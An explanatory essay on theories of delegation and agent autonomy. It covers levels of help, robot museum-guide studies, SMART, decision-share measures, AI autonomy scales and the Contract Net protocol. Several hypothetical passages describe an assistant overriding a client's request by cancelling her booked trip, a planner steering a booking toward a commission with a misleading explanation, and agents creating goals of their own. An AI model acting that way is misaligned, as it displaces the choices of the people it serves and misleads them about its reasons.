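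People may accept initiative in one situation and reject it in another. In *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026), a design study of robotic furniture for older people, participants often wanted the furniture to ask for confirmation before it closed a drawer or moved. They welcomed unrequested help when their hands were full or during routine tasks such as taking medication, but otherwise preferred the furniture to wait for a request. They also wanted to know in advance what it would do and why. A drawer that closes unexpectedly can hurt somebody, so these preferences may not carry over to an assistant that only makes bookings, although that assistant can also do harm by paying for something too early.

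### Levels of help

A contractor that adopts a task does not have to do exactly what the client asked. Suppose the client specifies part of her travel plan. She wants the 8:10 train to Turin on Thursday and a hotel near the station, within her budget of 400 euros, so that she can attend a meeting on Friday morning.

An assistant that books just that train and hotel gives literal help. If it also reserves a taxi from the hotel to the meeting, it gives overhelp, because it adds a step that serves the client's larger plan without changing what the client asked for.

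In critical help, the contractor achieves the result the client wanted but uses a different method. The assistant finds that the 8:10 has sold out and books the 7:40, which still gets the client to Turin on Thursday within her budget. If it both changes the train and reserves the taxi, it gives critical overhelp.

Hyper-critical help departs furthest from the request. The client has forgotten that her daughter graduates on Thursday evening, but the assistant sees it in her calendar. Instead of booking the train and hotel, it arranges for her to join the meeting by video. It has neither performed the delegated actions nor produced the delegated result, but it has acted on an interest the client overlooked when she made the request.

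Later accounts of the theory also include sub-help, in which the contractor achieves only part of the task. For instance, the assistant may book the train but find no hotel within the budget.

To give more than literal help, the assistant needs to know or infer something about the plan the task belongs to. It can reserve a suitable taxi only if it knows about the meeting, and it can notice a clash with the graduation only if it can read the calendar. A client who keeps the purpose of a task private loses help she might have wanted.

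### Conflicts with a helpful contractor

Falcone and Castelfranchi use the term "collaborative conflict" for a clash caused by the contractor trying to help the client more than she asked. They see good reasons to allow such attempts, because the client's request may be faulty. The action she asks for may be impossible, useless, self-defeating or dangerous for her other goals, or there may be a better way to meet her needs.

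In their view, most of these clashes end quickly, because the contractor means well and the client has usually entitled it to take some initiative. They use "entitled" to mean that both know the client is committed not to oppose the initiative or be astonished by it. For example, a client who knows that her assistant books another train when her first choice is sold out will be glad to find a ticket for the 7:40.

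Some clashes are more serious because the contractor's initiative damages the client's plan. Suppose the client and her colleague had agreed to rehearse their presentation on the 8:10. The 7:40 gets her to Turin on time but ruins the rehearsal, which the assistant knew nothing about. Or suppose the colleague has already ordered a taxi, so the one the assistant reserves is a waste of money. Falcone and Castelfranchi attribute both problems to a lack of coordination, a constant danger when several agents each carry out part of a plan. The client and the contractor may also disagree about what an action will achieve. For example, the assistant may expect the 7:40 to arrive on time, while the client knows from experience that it never does.

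The client may also object because the contractor has exceeded its role. If company rules allow only the travel office to change an employee's train, she may reject the assistant's change even if the 7:40 is cheaper, faster and better for her. A more competent assistant would avoid many coordination problems and make fewer mistakes about trains, but it would still have no right to make the change. Falcone and Castelfranchi acknowledge that an analysis based on plans does not fully cover conflicts over role and status.

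### Widening and narrowing the delegation

The client can change how much freedom she gives the contractor while the work is under way. Researchers call this adjustable autonomy, and many saw it as something the user does to the system. Falcone and Castelfranchi (2001), in *The Human in the Loop of a Delegated Agent*, argued that adjustment is "bilateral", because the contractor can have cooperative reasons to change the delegation too. Either side can widen or narrow it. The adjustment can also affect only one aspect of a task.

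After the assistant books a hotel an hour from the centre, the client narrows the delegation by asking to approve future hotels, though she still lets the assistant choose trains. In Falcone and Castelfranchi's terms, this is a crisis of trust in only some of the assistant's abilities. If the assistant then picks several good hotels, she may stop asking to approve its choices, which would widen the delegation again.

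Real clients also seem to change their minds about how much to delegate. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) studied how blind people used a navigation robot. When a crowd blocked the way, a user could delegate the encounter to the robot by pressing a button that made it call out "Excuse me". Users' choices depended on the situation and on how their trust in the robot developed. In some real conditions, they might find it more effective to let the robot take the lead.

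A contractor narrows its own freedom when it trusts itself less than the client trusts it. For example, an assistant allowed to choose any train may still ask before booking one that leaves at five in the morning. If the client doesn't answer in time, the assistant needs a rule for who decides. *Towards Natural Language Environment* (2026) observed a similar pattern when participants played household robots. They mostly acted with full autonomy on easy tasks, but some switched to partial autonomy when a task became more demanding, such as when they needed a person to confirm whether an object was rubbish. In joint tasks, some gave up nearly all their autonomy and followed another robot or the human. Because people played the robots, the study shows how people think a sensible robot would behave, but not whether an actual robot can tell when it needs help.

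The contractor widens the delegation when it gives critical help or overhelp. It may act first and explain later, or go back to the client and propose a change. Falcone and Castelfranchi treat the contractor's permission to start or reopen negotiations as a separate form of autonomy, which they call meta-autonomy. For example, an assistant with little freedom to choose a different train can still be very useful if it may propose one to the client.

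### A robot that chooses how to help

Filippo Cantucci, a researcher at the same institute, and Falcone built the levels of help into a robot. *Towards trustworthiness and transparency in social human-robot interaction* (Cantucci and Falcone, 2020) describes a design in which the robot adjusts its autonomy each time a user delegates a task. The robot also evaluates how reliably it can profile the user, which matters because misreading her could lead it to replace a good request with a bad guess. After the task, the robot explains its choice.

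Cantucci and Falcone (2022), in *Collaborative Autonomy*, developed the design for a museum assistant and ran it on Nao, a small humanoid robot. The robot asks a visitor which periods of art she likes and dislikes and how much detail she wants. It uses her answers to build a profile and attribute beliefs, goals and plans to her. The goals include "active goals", which she did not mention but which someone with her profile might have or be interested in. The robot also represents the curators' goals, including how important they consider each period, and weighs them against the visitor's wishes.

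In the pilot study, the robot used this information to choose a virtual tour by a fixed rule. If the curators gave the visitor's favourite period the highest rating for importance, the robot offered that period. Otherwise it looked for a top-rated period in the same broad category, preferably with the level of detail she wanted. If there was none, it looked for a somewhat less important period in a neighbouring category. If that failed too, it chose at random from the remaining periods she had not rejected. One visitor asked for Cubism and got Expressionism, because the curators rated Cubism low and Expressionism high, and both belong to modern art.

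Twenty-six people took part, each visiting one tour. Eleven received the period they had asked for (literal help) and fifteen received a different one (critical help). Average satisfaction with the recommendation, on a five-point scale, was 4.36 after literal help and 3 after critical help, a statistically significant difference. Of the fifteen who received critical help, four gave the lowest mark, four the middle mark and seven a higher one. Cantucci and Falcone reported that 73 percent of this group approved, counting the middle marks as positive. If only the higher marks count, 47 percent approved.

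The comparison is weak because the rule, rather than chance, assigned people to the two groups. Everyone who named a period that the curators rated highly got that period, and everyone else got something different. The groups therefore differed in taste as well as in the help they received. The pilot also gives only weak evidence about the value of explanations. After hearing the robot's reasons, six people chose to answer the survey again. The three who had received literal help kept their satisfaction ratings, while two of the three who had received critical help raised theirs.

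*Redefining User Expectations* (Cantucci, Falcone and Marini, 2023) reports a larger experiment that avoided the problem of unequal groups by giving every participant both kinds of help, in varying order. The participants were 84 visitors to the Palazzo delle Esposizioni in Rome. For literal help, the robot selected the most important works from the visitor's favourite period. For critical help, it could include important works from other periods, and it considered the visitor's dislikes and tolerance for crowds. The museum was virtual, so the experimenters simulated crowds by corrupting the images and adding background noise.

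Cantucci, Marini and Falcone (2024), in *Effects of Robot's Adaptive Autonomy on Users Experience in a Museum Scenario*, reported the same experiment again. Average satisfaction with the tour was higher after critical help (3.52 out of 5) than after literal help (3.17), but satisfaction with the robot's choice was lower (3.48 against 3.82). Both differences were significant. Visitors were also slightly more surprised by critical help, at 3.49 against 3.25 on a scale from −5 to 5. They seem to have preferred the tours that departed from their request, but to have been less happy with the robot's choice to depart from it, as one would expect from the theory of collaborative conflict.

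The wording of the questions weakens this interpretation. The experimenters measured satisfaction with the robot's behaviour by asking visitors how they felt about its choice compared with the artistic habits the visitors had described. A tour devoted entirely to their favourite period had an obvious advantage on that question. The lower score for critical help may mean only that visitors noticed the mismatch, not that they resented the robot's initiative. Literal help was at a disadvantage on the other question because it ignored the tolerance for crowds that visitors had stated. A human guide who took a request literally would probably still avoid a noisy room for someone who said she hated noise.

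Satisfaction with the tour rose only among visitors who received critical help on their first tour, although the researchers' discussion describes the finding as independent of order. Perhaps visitors liked the second tour less whatever it contained. That would exaggerate the gain in one group and hide it in the other, but the average across both groups would still be sound. Or perhaps critical help impresses only people who haven't just been given what they asked for. The published results don't show which explanation is right.

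### When a means is also a goal

One difficulty with the theory is that the same act can count as a choice of means or a change of goal, depending on how one describes what the client wanted. When the visitor asked for Cubism and the robot switched to Expressionism, Cantucci and Falcone classify the switch as critical help, in which the contractor achieves the client's goal by other means. They are right if her goal was to see an important collection of modern art. But if she wanted to see Cubist paintings, the robot did not achieve her goal, and the switch looks more like hyper-critical help.

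The difficulty arises whenever a client delegates an open task, because a plan consists of goals within goals. If the assistant delegates the ticket to a booking service, the assistant's means, a seat on the 8:10, becomes the goal of the service's task. Falcone and Castelfranchi define goal autonomy as being allowed to "have/find goals". Every contractor that makes a plan finds goals, so the definition, taken literally, would count all planning as goal autonomy.

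One solution is to state the distinction relative to a particular goal of the client. Castelfranchi (2011) calls autonomy a "goal-centered" notion, which supports this approach. Let p be the goal the client delegated. The contractor's executive autonomy with respect to p covers every goal it adopts in order to achieve p. Its motivational autonomy covers whether it adopts p at all, and any goals it pursues for other reasons. In the notation of the 2011 lecture, a sub-goal q that belongs to executive autonomy would satisfy

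(R-Goal x q (Goal x p))

so that the contractor x has the goal q because, and for as long as, it has the goal p.

This makes the boundary sharp in principle and testable in practice, by withdrawing the client's goal and seeing what the contractor stops doing. A client who watches only successful trips could not tell an assistant that wants the seat as a means from one that wants it for its own sake, because the two may behave identically until she withdraws the goal.

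The relative definition also clarifies what happens when contractors delegate further. If the booking service can refuse the assistant's request, it has motivational autonomy with respect to the ticket, although to the client the ticket is only a means. If the service refuses, the assistant has one fewer way to get her to Turin. One agent's motivational autonomy can therefore limit the executive autonomy of another agent that depends on it.

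Hyper-critical help is still hard to classify. When the assistant reserves a taxi to the meeting, it serves a goal that the client has, even if she did not delegate it. When it cancels the trip because of the graduation, it acts on an interest she did not have in mind. The 2011 definition of goal adoption requires the contractor to believe that the client has the goal, but the assistant believes at most that she would have it if she looked at her calendar. It is deciding on her behalf what she ought to want, which is neither choosing a means to the delegated goal nor following a motive unrelated to her.

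The distinction between executive and motivational autonomy therefore still holds, as long as one always states the client's goal. It is less useful for measuring danger. An assistant that cancels the client's medical appointment to get her onto the 8:10, or pays for the ticket with money she had set aside for rent, has stayed within its executive autonomy with respect to the trip. To prevent such plans, the client has to forbid them explicitly or trust the assistant to consider her other goals.

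### Contractors with goals of their own

In their 1999 paper, Falcone and Castelfranchi exclude any goals the contractor may have of its own from its autonomy when they introduce open delegation, and they ignore such goals again when they define degrees of autonomy. On their scale, a contractor is more autonomous the more open its task is, the more checks the client gives up or hands over to it, and the more decisions the client leaves to it. The scale measures executive autonomy but not the power to refuse. A freelance planner and an assistant that must accept every request get the same score if they receive the same task on the same terms.

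The conditions for strict delegation have the same gap. They require the contractor to be committed to the client and to intend to do the task for her, but do not cover why it agreed or whether it could have declined. An assistant that automatically adopts every request could meet all of them if its designers gave it the right beliefs and intentions.

Falcone and Castelfranchi had a good reason for the omission. By assuming that the contractor wants only to help, they could show that delegation leads to conflict even then. Making contractors more loyal would not prevent a collaborative conflict over a missed rehearsal. They also knew that the wider theory needed to cover more, and in later work they listed goal autonomy alongside discretion, autonomy in delegation and autonomy in control.

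Still, the omission makes open delegation look safer than it is. Suppose a hotel on the far side of Turin pays the planner a commission. The client asks for a room near the station, but the planner books the distant hotel and explains that the rooms near the station are noisy. This formally counts as critical help, since the client still has a bed within her budget. A planner who really cared about the noise might make the same booking and give the same explanation. Falcone and Castelfranchi expect most collaborative conflicts to end quickly because the contractor intends to help, but the client doesn't know whether this planner has that intention.

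The museum robot has no interests of its own, but it raises nearly the same problem. It sent the Cubism enthusiast to Expressionism because of what the curators considered important. Cantucci and Falcone assume that the curators' goals serve the visitor's satisfaction, and in a museum they often will. But a shop could program the same kind of robot to weigh its suppliers' wishes and call the result by the same name.

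When a client leaves a task open to a purely helpful contractor, the main risk is that it will misjudge what she needs. A contractor with goals of its own can also use any decision she leaves open to pursue those goals against her interests, so she has to judge its motives as well as its competence. Checking the result may not be enough, since the distant hotel passes a check on price and availability. She would have to compare the choice with the alternatives the planner rejected, which takes much of the time she hoped to save by delegating.

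## The SMART framework: autonomy as generating one's own goals

Falcone and Castelfranchi left a contractor's own goals out of their scale of autonomy. In *Goal Generation and Adoption in Hierarchical Agent Models*, Luck and d'Inverno (1995) instead defined autonomy solely as the ability to generate one's own goals. An agent with this ability is autonomous on their account, however little freedom it has in carrying out a task. They later developed the idea into a theory called SMART (Structured and Modular Agents and Relationship Types).

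### Objects, agents and autonomous agents

Luck and d'Inverno start from a dictionary sense of "agent" as one who acts for another. In their framework, anything with features and abilities is an object. An object becomes an agent when it serves a goal, a state of affairs to bring about. An autonomous agent also has motivations, which are desires or preferences that can lead it to generate or adopt goals.

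This makes many things agents. A cup on a table is only an object, but a cup that holds someone's coffee is that person's agent for storing coffee. The cup satisfies a goal without having one of its own, and it becomes only an object again when the coffee is gone. Observers can also disagree about whether a cup is an agent. A waiter who thinks a half-full cup of lemon tea belongs to a customer will leave it on the table, while one who thinks it serves nobody will clear it away. A robot that rivets panels is an agent, even if its goal is only implicit in its hardware design, whereas a robot that moves its arm at random is only an object.

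Castelfranchi would not call the cup an agent, because it has no goals of its own that regulate what it does. The broader definition lets Luck and d'Inverno describe cups, programs and people in the same terms when asking who is using what, and for which purpose. They call an agent without motivations a server agent. The freelance travel planner is an autonomous agent, while the software assistant that accepts every request and the client's suitcase are both server agents. The hierarchy ignores executive autonomy, so the assistant's ability to plan a whole trip does not change its class.

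### Where a chain of goals begins

If an agent is something that serves another's goal, every agent needs another agent to supply that goal. A hotel's booking system serves the assistant, and the assistant serves the client. If the client also only served someone else, the chain would need a further agent, and so on without end. In *Autonomy*, Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe stop this regress by starting every chain of adopted goals with an agent that generates goals from its own motivations.

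SMART's example of a motivation is greed, which can give an agent a reason to adopt the goal of robbing a bank. The goal describes a state of affairs that the agent could achieve, whereas greed does not. This difference keeps the regress from starting again inside the agent. If greed were another goal, we could ask which further goal it served, but a motivation in SMART doesn't derive from anything else the agent wants.

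By this argument, something must start each chain, but a motivation could still have an outside cause. Luck and colleagues treat an agent's motivations as innate and dependent on what kind of agent it is. The argument also allows more than one autonomous agent in a chain. The client may hire a planner, who takes on the trip for the fee and then hires a clerk. The planner or the clerk can break this chain by refusing, whereas a chain made up of server agents breaks only when something goes wrong.

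### How an autonomous agent generates a goal

Luck and d'Inverno wrote their definitions in Z, a notation based on set theory that software engineers use to specify what a program must do. One definition describes how an autonomous agent generates goals. The agent has a repository of goals it knows about. A function gives every set of these goals a number for how well achieving them would satisfy the agent's motivations, considering the goals it already has. The agent picks a set that no other set beats and adds it to its current goals. In simplified notation, it chooses a set G such that, for every other set H in the repository,

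effect(motivations, current goals, G) ≥ effect(motivations, current goals, H)

and its new goals are its current goals together with G.

Their example is a robot that fits tyres on a production line. It is motivated to achieve (by fitting tyres), to satisfy a "hunger" for electric power, and to avoid breaking down. Suppose fitting the next tyre has an effect of 5, while recharging has an effect of 2 when the battery is full and 9 when it is nearly empty. If the robot can't do both at once, it fits tyres until the battery runs low and then goes to the charger without being told to. If it is about to overheat, it can generate the goal of pausing. In their later version, Luck and colleagues describe each motivation by its kind, its strength and whether that strength can vary, so hunger can grow while another motivation stays constant.

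"Generating" a goal here means retrieving one from the repository, and the definition doesn't cover how goals get there. If a designer fills the repository with goals concerning tyres, charging and pauses, those are the only goals the robot can ever have, and it decides only which to pursue and when. The robot still decides more than a server agent does, but less than the phrase "its own goals" suggests.

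The 1995 definition also only allows an agent to add goals, although the robot in the example must replace one goal with another. Luck and colleagues later allow an agent to destroy some of its goals when doing so better satisfies its motivations. Without this ability, an autonomous agent could decline a job but could not withdraw from one it had accepted.

### How each kind of entity takes on a goal

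SMART uses "adoption" more loosely than Castelfranchi does, since a cup can adopt its owner's goal without believing anything about what the owner wants. How someone can get an entity to adopt a goal depends on what kind of entity it is.

Anyone who wants to store tea can use an idle cup. But suppose Steve is using the cup as a paperweight when Mark wants it for tea. Mark could try to share it, drinking from it while it stays on top of the papers, ask Steve to release it, or take it and risk a quarrel. Whatever he does, he has to consider Steve's use of the cup, but not the wishes of the cup itself, since it has no goals of its own.

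If Michael wants Steve to help him write a paper, he has to persuade him. Steve will help only if he benefits in terms of his own motivations, and he may refuse. Luck and colleagues also describe an unlikely case in which Steve incapacitates Mark and uses him as a hat stand. An observer could then ascribe to Mark the goal of holding hats, though Mark never adopted it. An autonomous agent can therefore refuse to adopt a goal, but others may still use its body for their own purposes.

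The same analysis applies to a colleague who wants the client's software assistant to book a trip to Milan. She has to consider what the assistant is already doing and for whom. She can add her trip to its work, ask the client to release it, or overwrite the client's request. Overwriting the request may anger the client, but the assistant won't resist, so the client has to protect herself by other means, such as a password. A planner would not switch so easily, because the colleague would have to offer her something. But a good enough offer might work, so a contractor's motivational autonomy doesn't guarantee loyalty to the client.

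### Autonomy as a share in a decision

Luck and colleagues hold that autonomy has no degrees, because an agent either can generate its own goals or cannot. They call this the strong view and contrast it with a weak view that equates autonomy with independence from others. K. Suzanne Barber and Cheryl Martin of the University of Texas at Austin developed a version of the weak view.

Barber and Martin (2002), in *Autonomy of Decision-Makers in Coalitions*, measure autonomy separately for each goal. An agent is more autonomous with respect to a goal the less other agents intervene in its decisions about how to pursue it. Others can intervene by changing the agent's environment, by influencing its beliefs, or by taking part in decisions about its subgoals and tasks. Barber and Martin treat freedom from this last kind of intervention as the main dimension of autonomy. A message that assigns a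 task also changes the agent's beliefs about what the sender wants, but they classify it by its main effect, which is on goals. They add that an agent with authority over another can assign it a task without convincing it that the task is worth doing.

Luck and colleagues summarise an earlier paper in which Barber and Martin related an agent's autonomy to its part in making a decision. An agent that decides alone has complete autonomy, one that decides with others has less as more agents take part, and a "command-driven" agent, which has no part in the decision, has none. On the simplest reading, each of *n* equal participants has a share of 1/*n*.

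Suppose a planner, her client and the client's travel office divide the decisions about the Turin trip as follows.

| Decision | Who makes it | Planner's share |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel | Planner | 1 |
| Train | Planner, client and travel office | 1/3 |
| Spending limit | Client | 0 |

If the travel office stops helping to choose the train, the planner's share of that decision rises to 1/2. An overall score would also require judging how much each decision matters. With the original shares and equal weights, the planner scores (1 + 1/3 + 0)/3, or about 0.44. If the spending limit counts for half and the other two decisions for a quarter each, she scores about 0.33, although the arrangement is the same.

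Barber and Martin avoid this problem by keeping the scores for different goals apart and leaving the goals' importance to a separate argument. They illustrate this with a thermostat, which autonomously keeps a room within a temperature range but doesn't choose its own set point. They argue that people who disagree about whether a thermostat is autonomous are disagreeing about which of these goals matters more.

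Counting participants also assumes that they have equal influence. By this count, the planner has a third of the train decision whether the three vote by majority or the client can veto any train the others choose. The client has more control with a veto, so an accurate measure would have to account for the voting rule.

Like Falcone and Castelfranchi's scale, the measure starts from a goal the agent already has, so an assistant that must accept every request still scores 1 for a trip it plans alone. The assistant's lack of motivational autonomy shows up only one level higher, where its purpose is to serve the client. It scores 0 there because the client decides which tasks serve that purpose. The two scores together describe the assistant quite well, but only if someone also measures autonomy at the higher level.

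For designers, the main advantage of a graded measure is that agents can adjust the property it measures, which they could not do if that property were all-or-nothing. Barber and Martin describe agents that reorganise themselves while they work, changing who makes the decisions for a goal and who has to carry them out. Luck and colleagues accept independence as a practical approximation of autonomy because agents can adjust it, but they deny that the two are the same.

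### When an autonomous agent gives up independence

An autonomous agent can choose to let others make its decisions. According to Luck and colleagues, it may generate the goal of accepting a supervisor or joining a group if that serves its interests. People do this when they defer to an expert in a field they know little about. For example, a planner who can't keep up with rail strikes may join an agency and let its specialists choose every train.

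On Barber and Martin's measure, her share in the choice of train falls from 1 to 0. On the strong view, she is as autonomous as before, because her own motivations led her to join and she still has them. Luck and colleagues write that an agent in this position can choose to "relinquish its autonomy", but by their definition it gives up only its independence.

The planner has a reason to stay as long as the arrangement serves her. If the agency starts choosing bad trains, her motivations give her a reason to leave. If a contract prevents her from leaving, the strong view becomes less informative. It still counts her as autonomous because she can generate the goal of leaving, even if she cannot act on it.

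A client who hires a strongly autonomous agent also has a problem controlling it. Luck and colleagues point out that, by definition, nobody can control such autonomy from outside, though a designer can give the agent motivations that guide and constrain what it does. They warn that strong autonomy could be very dangerous in tank or missile control and suggest that other kinds of control may suit safety-critical systems better. They also propose research into ways of coercing agents, perhaps including some equivalent of drugging or hypnosis. Such methods would give users more control by removing the voluntary adoption of goals that, on Luck and colleagues' account, distinguishes autonomous agents from servers.

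### Autonomy as the absence of retained authority

In the theoretical paper *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (September 2026), João Dias Ferreira calls an agent autonomous if nobody retains authority over it, regardless of where its goals came from. A person holds that authority through a mandate, a record of what the agent may do on their behalf. They create the mandate by authorising the agent and can revoke it. An agent under a mandate is called a delegated agent.

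Holding a mandate over an agent is different from owning it. A company may run a travel assistant on its servers while a customer holds the mandate over it. The company can shut the assistant down, and the customer can revoke the mandate, which ends the assistant's authority to act for her. If nobody holds a mandate, the owner is responsible for the agent, but the agent still counts as autonomous.

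Ferreira applies the definition to some familiar machines. A self-driving car is a delegated agent however well it drives, because its owner sets the destination and can override the trip. A thermostat's set point is a minimal mandate, since somebody recorded it and can change it. But the thermostat is only a "delegated system", because it does not weigh its situation as an agent must. If one agent builds another and keeps no authority over it, the new agent is autonomous from its first step.

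Under this definition, an instruction is a command only if it comes from an authenticated source with authority over the agent. Any other request, including a demand in a fraudulent email, is evidence for the agent to consider. Nobody has authority over an autonomous agent, so it receives no commands. Treating requests as evidence is close to Castelfranchi's double filter, in which a request first gives the agent a belief about what somebody wants.

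### A robot on which the three views disagree

Suppose the tyre-fitting robot with motivations works in a factory that has authorised it to fit tyres and can revoke or override its goals. The robot and a foreman decide the order of the jobs together. In SMART, the robot is autonomous because it generates goals from its motivations. On Barber and Martin's measure, it has half the maximum autonomy over that decision. In Ferreira's theory, it is not autonomous, because it works under a mandate.

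The verdicts change if a developer writes a program that buys cheap tickets to Turin and resells them. The developer gives the program some money, then permanently gives up all authority over it. The program weighs each fare and learns from its results, so assume it qualifies as an agent in Ferreira's sense. It has no motivations from which to generate any goal other than its assigned one, so it is not autonomous under SMART.

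| Case | SMART | Barber and Martin's measure | Retained authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyre robot that shares decisions with a foreman | Autonomous | 1/2 for the order of jobs | Delegated |
| Ticket program without a client | Not autonomous | 1 for how it trades | Autonomous |

SMART rightly emphasizes what the robot will do on its own, because the foreman needs to know that it may leave the line to recharge without being assigned that task. Barber and Martin's measure describes how the robot and the foreman divide a particular decision, and it reflects the change if a second foreman joins them and the robot's share falls to one third. Ferreira's definition identifies who answers for the machine. If the robot damages a car, the factory is responsible under the robot's mandate. If the ticket program cheats a passenger, she has no client to hold responsible and has to look for an owner.

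None of the three directly measures whether an agent can refuse a task, which is central to motivational autonomy. SMART comes closest because it lets any agent with motivations choose whether to adopt a goal. But the factory can override the robot's goal of pausing and make it fit tyres while it overheats. Castelfranchi's relational form of autonomy describes this robot better. The robot may be autonomous from a supplier who wants his tyres fitted first, because he would have to appeal to its motivations, but it is not autonomous from the factory.

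### What current scales of AI autonomy grade

Recent scales for AI agents are mostly based on how an agent and its user divide the work. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang define five levels by the user's role. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting an organisation's own AI agents by risk, adopts these levels and calls for stricter controls at higher levels. It traces the idea of graded automation to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment.

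The supply-chain framework *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* combines these levels with other scales. For each level, Trumpler and colleagues identify the stage of work where the agent takes over main responsibility from people.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | Where the agent takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs all the agent's actions | Execution |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and acts together with the agent | Forming tasks |
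| 3 | Consultant | Gives expertise and preferences when the agent asks | Breaking the goal into subgoals |
| 4 | Approver | Approves actions in specified risky situations | Interpreting the goal |
| 5 | Observer | Monitors the agent | Interpreting the goal |

Trumpler and colleagues state that people own the goal at every level. Even at level 5, where the user can only monitor the agent and use an emergency off switch, the agent interprets and pursues someone else's goal. In delegation theory's terms, the scale runs from closed to increasingly open delegation. It hardly covers motivational autonomy, except where a goal is so vague that interpreting it means partly choosing it.

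Some scales give the agent a slightly larger role. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and measures, includes a scale with a "collaborator" level at which people and AI coordinate goals as well as tasks. An agent at that level can discuss a goal, but the description doesn't include a right to decline one.

Trumpler and colleagues also propose a continuous score. The initiative rate is the proportion of tasks that the agent generates itself, and the consultation rate is the proportion for which it consults somebody else. With weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ that add up to 1, the score is

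autonomy = *w*₁ × initiative rate + *w*₂ × (1 − consultation rate)

If a travel assistant carries out ten tasks, of which it generates eight and asks about one, it has an initiative rate of 0.8 and a consultation rate of 0.1. With equal weights, it scores 0.85.

They tested the score in the beer distribution game, a simulation in which a factory, a distributor, a wholesaler and a retailer order and ship stock along a supply chain. Language-model agents played the four companies. Each agent started with goals to minimise its own costs, reduce swings in orders along the chain, and maintain a service level of at least 95 percent. The agents could break these goals into smaller tasks but could not delete them. Prompts based on the five levels encouraged the agents to consult the user more or less often. The simulated user approved every request, so consultation could be counted without changing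 what the agents did.

Across 240 runs, the scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.97. Higher scores went with significantly lower costs for the distributor and significantly higher costs for the retailer, with no significant relationship for the factory or the wholesaler. Trumpler and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a separate dimension from capability. The autonomy they scored is also separate from motivational autonomy, because an agent that scored 0.97 had no more power to delete its starting goals than one that scored 0.33.

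The agents had some influence over their goals, because the three they started with could conflict. A company that keeps more stock can serve its customers better but pays more to store it, so an agent had to decide how far to sacrifice one goal for another. The software also let an agent create a new top-level task that served none of the original three goals. The initiative rate would count such a task the same as a step towards an assigned goal, so deciding to corner the beer market would raise an agent's score as much as deciding to check its stock. The task system records which larger task each new one belongs to, so the researchers could count top-level tasks separately and see when an agent began to set its own goals.

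## The Contract Net protocol: sharing tasks among agents that may decline

No current scale of AI autonomy grades an agent's right to decline a task. Reid Smith, a researcher at Canada's Defence Research Establishment Atlantic, gave computers something close to that right in *The Contract Net Protocol* (1980). In the networks he described, processors work on a problem together because none has enough information to solve it alone. The network has no central controller, so a processor with work to share must find an idle one suited to it, while idle processors look for suitable work. Smith solved this "connection problem" with an exchange of messages that resembles a contract negotiation between businesses.

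Smith calls each processor a node and the client a "manager". Any node can be a client or a contractor, and is often both at once in different contracts.

### From announcement to report

Smith demonstrated the protocol in a simulated network that maps vehicle traffic over a large area. Some of its nodes can process signals but have no sensors. They act as clients and look for contractors among the sensor nodes, which have little processing power.

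A client starts by announcing a task, usually to every node. The announcement contains a short description of the task, the conditions a contractor must meet, a list of what a bid should include, and a deadline. In Smith's example, node 25 announces a signal-gathering task for nodes that have a sensor and are in a certain area. It asks bidders for their position and the names and types of their sensors.

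Every node that receives the announcement checks whether it meets the conditions and, if so, ranks the task against others on offer. A sensor node favors the nearest client, because distance can cause communication problems, while a client favors sensors of different types spread across its area. Smith thought a single priority number was not enough to rank tasks, partly because using one assumes that all nodes judge importance the same way.

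An idle node can bid for the task it ranks highest or wait for a better one. For example, node 42 bids by sending the client, node 25, its position and a list of its three sensors. The client ranks the bids it receives. It can award the contract as soon as a satisfactory bid arrives, or wait for the deadline and take the best. The award message contains the full details of the task, and in this case node 25 tells node 42 to use two of its sensors.

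The contractor then does the work and reports the result. If the client asks for interim reports, the contractor pauses after each one until the client tells it to continue. If the client ends the contract early, the contractor and any subcontractors must stop.

### When a node uses each form of autonomy

| Step | What the contractor decides | Form of autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Nothing, since the client chooses whom to tell | Neither |
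| Eligibility check | Nothing, since the client sets the conditions | Neither |
| Ranking and bid | Whether to seek this task, another one or none | Motivational |
| Award | Nothing, since its bid already binds it | Neither |
| Execution | How to do the work and what to subcontract, within the client's specification | Executive |
| Report | What to report, in the form the client asked for | Executive, to a small extent |

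A node declines a task by not bidding for it, and normally it doesn't have to give a reason. Once it bids, it can't refuse the award. Smith considered letting nodes refuse awards, as they could in an earlier system, but each transaction would then need at least one extra message. The contract thus has the mutual commitment of strict delegation, and the contractor commits when it bids.

A contractor has seen only the short description when it bids. Smith kept announcements short to reduce traffic, and the full details come with the award. This hardly matters when one team has programmed all the nodes, but when different teams have, a client could describe a task misleadingly and bind a contractor to work it would have declined. For example, a travel-planning agent might bid for "a hotel booking in Turin" and then learn that the booking is for two hundred people.

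Two extensions change how a node declines. In the first, a client whose announcement gets no bids can repeat it and require an immediate answer. A node that declines must then reply that it is busy, ineligible or more interested in other work. The client uses the answers to decide whether to wait or relax its conditions. In the second, a client that has already chosen a node sends it the contract without bidding. The node may refuse and state why. Unless its programmer has written a rule for such cases, it accepts if it is eligible and knows how to handle the task.

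### One job and three planners

Suppose a client needs someone to arrange her trip to Turin this morning, and three freelance planners could do it. Each has a commitment of their own.

| Planner | Cost of arranging the trip | Existing commitment | Loss if the trip comes first | Full cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | €20 | A group booking at a fare that expires at noon | €70 | €90 |
| Bruno | €35 | Invoices he meant to send this morning | €5 | €40 |
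| Carla | €50 | A phone call at four o'clock | €0 | €50 |

The bids from Smith's sensor nodes don't include prices, but a client can ask for any information in a bid, so the client here asks for a price. We assume for now that the planners bid their full cost. Ada doesn't bid, because nobody would pay €90. Bruno bids €40 and Carla bids €50, so Bruno gets the job. The total cost is €40, and the only goal displaced is sending Bruno's invoices, which he chose to postpone.

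Suppose a travel office can order any of the three to take the job. It knows what each charges for such trips but not what other work they have, so it picks Ada. Arranging the trip costs €20, but the group misses its fare and loses €70, so the total cost is €90. The order sets back the goals of the group, which had no part in the decision, and of Ada, who had promised to book for them. The client may well prefer this result, since she pays €20 instead of €40 and never hears about the group.

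An office that knew about all three commitments would also have chosen Bruno, for the same total of €40. The lower cost therefore comes from information, which free bidding tends to reveal because each planner knows their own diary. But the office would have displaced Bruno's goal without asking him, leaving him with less motivational autonomy.

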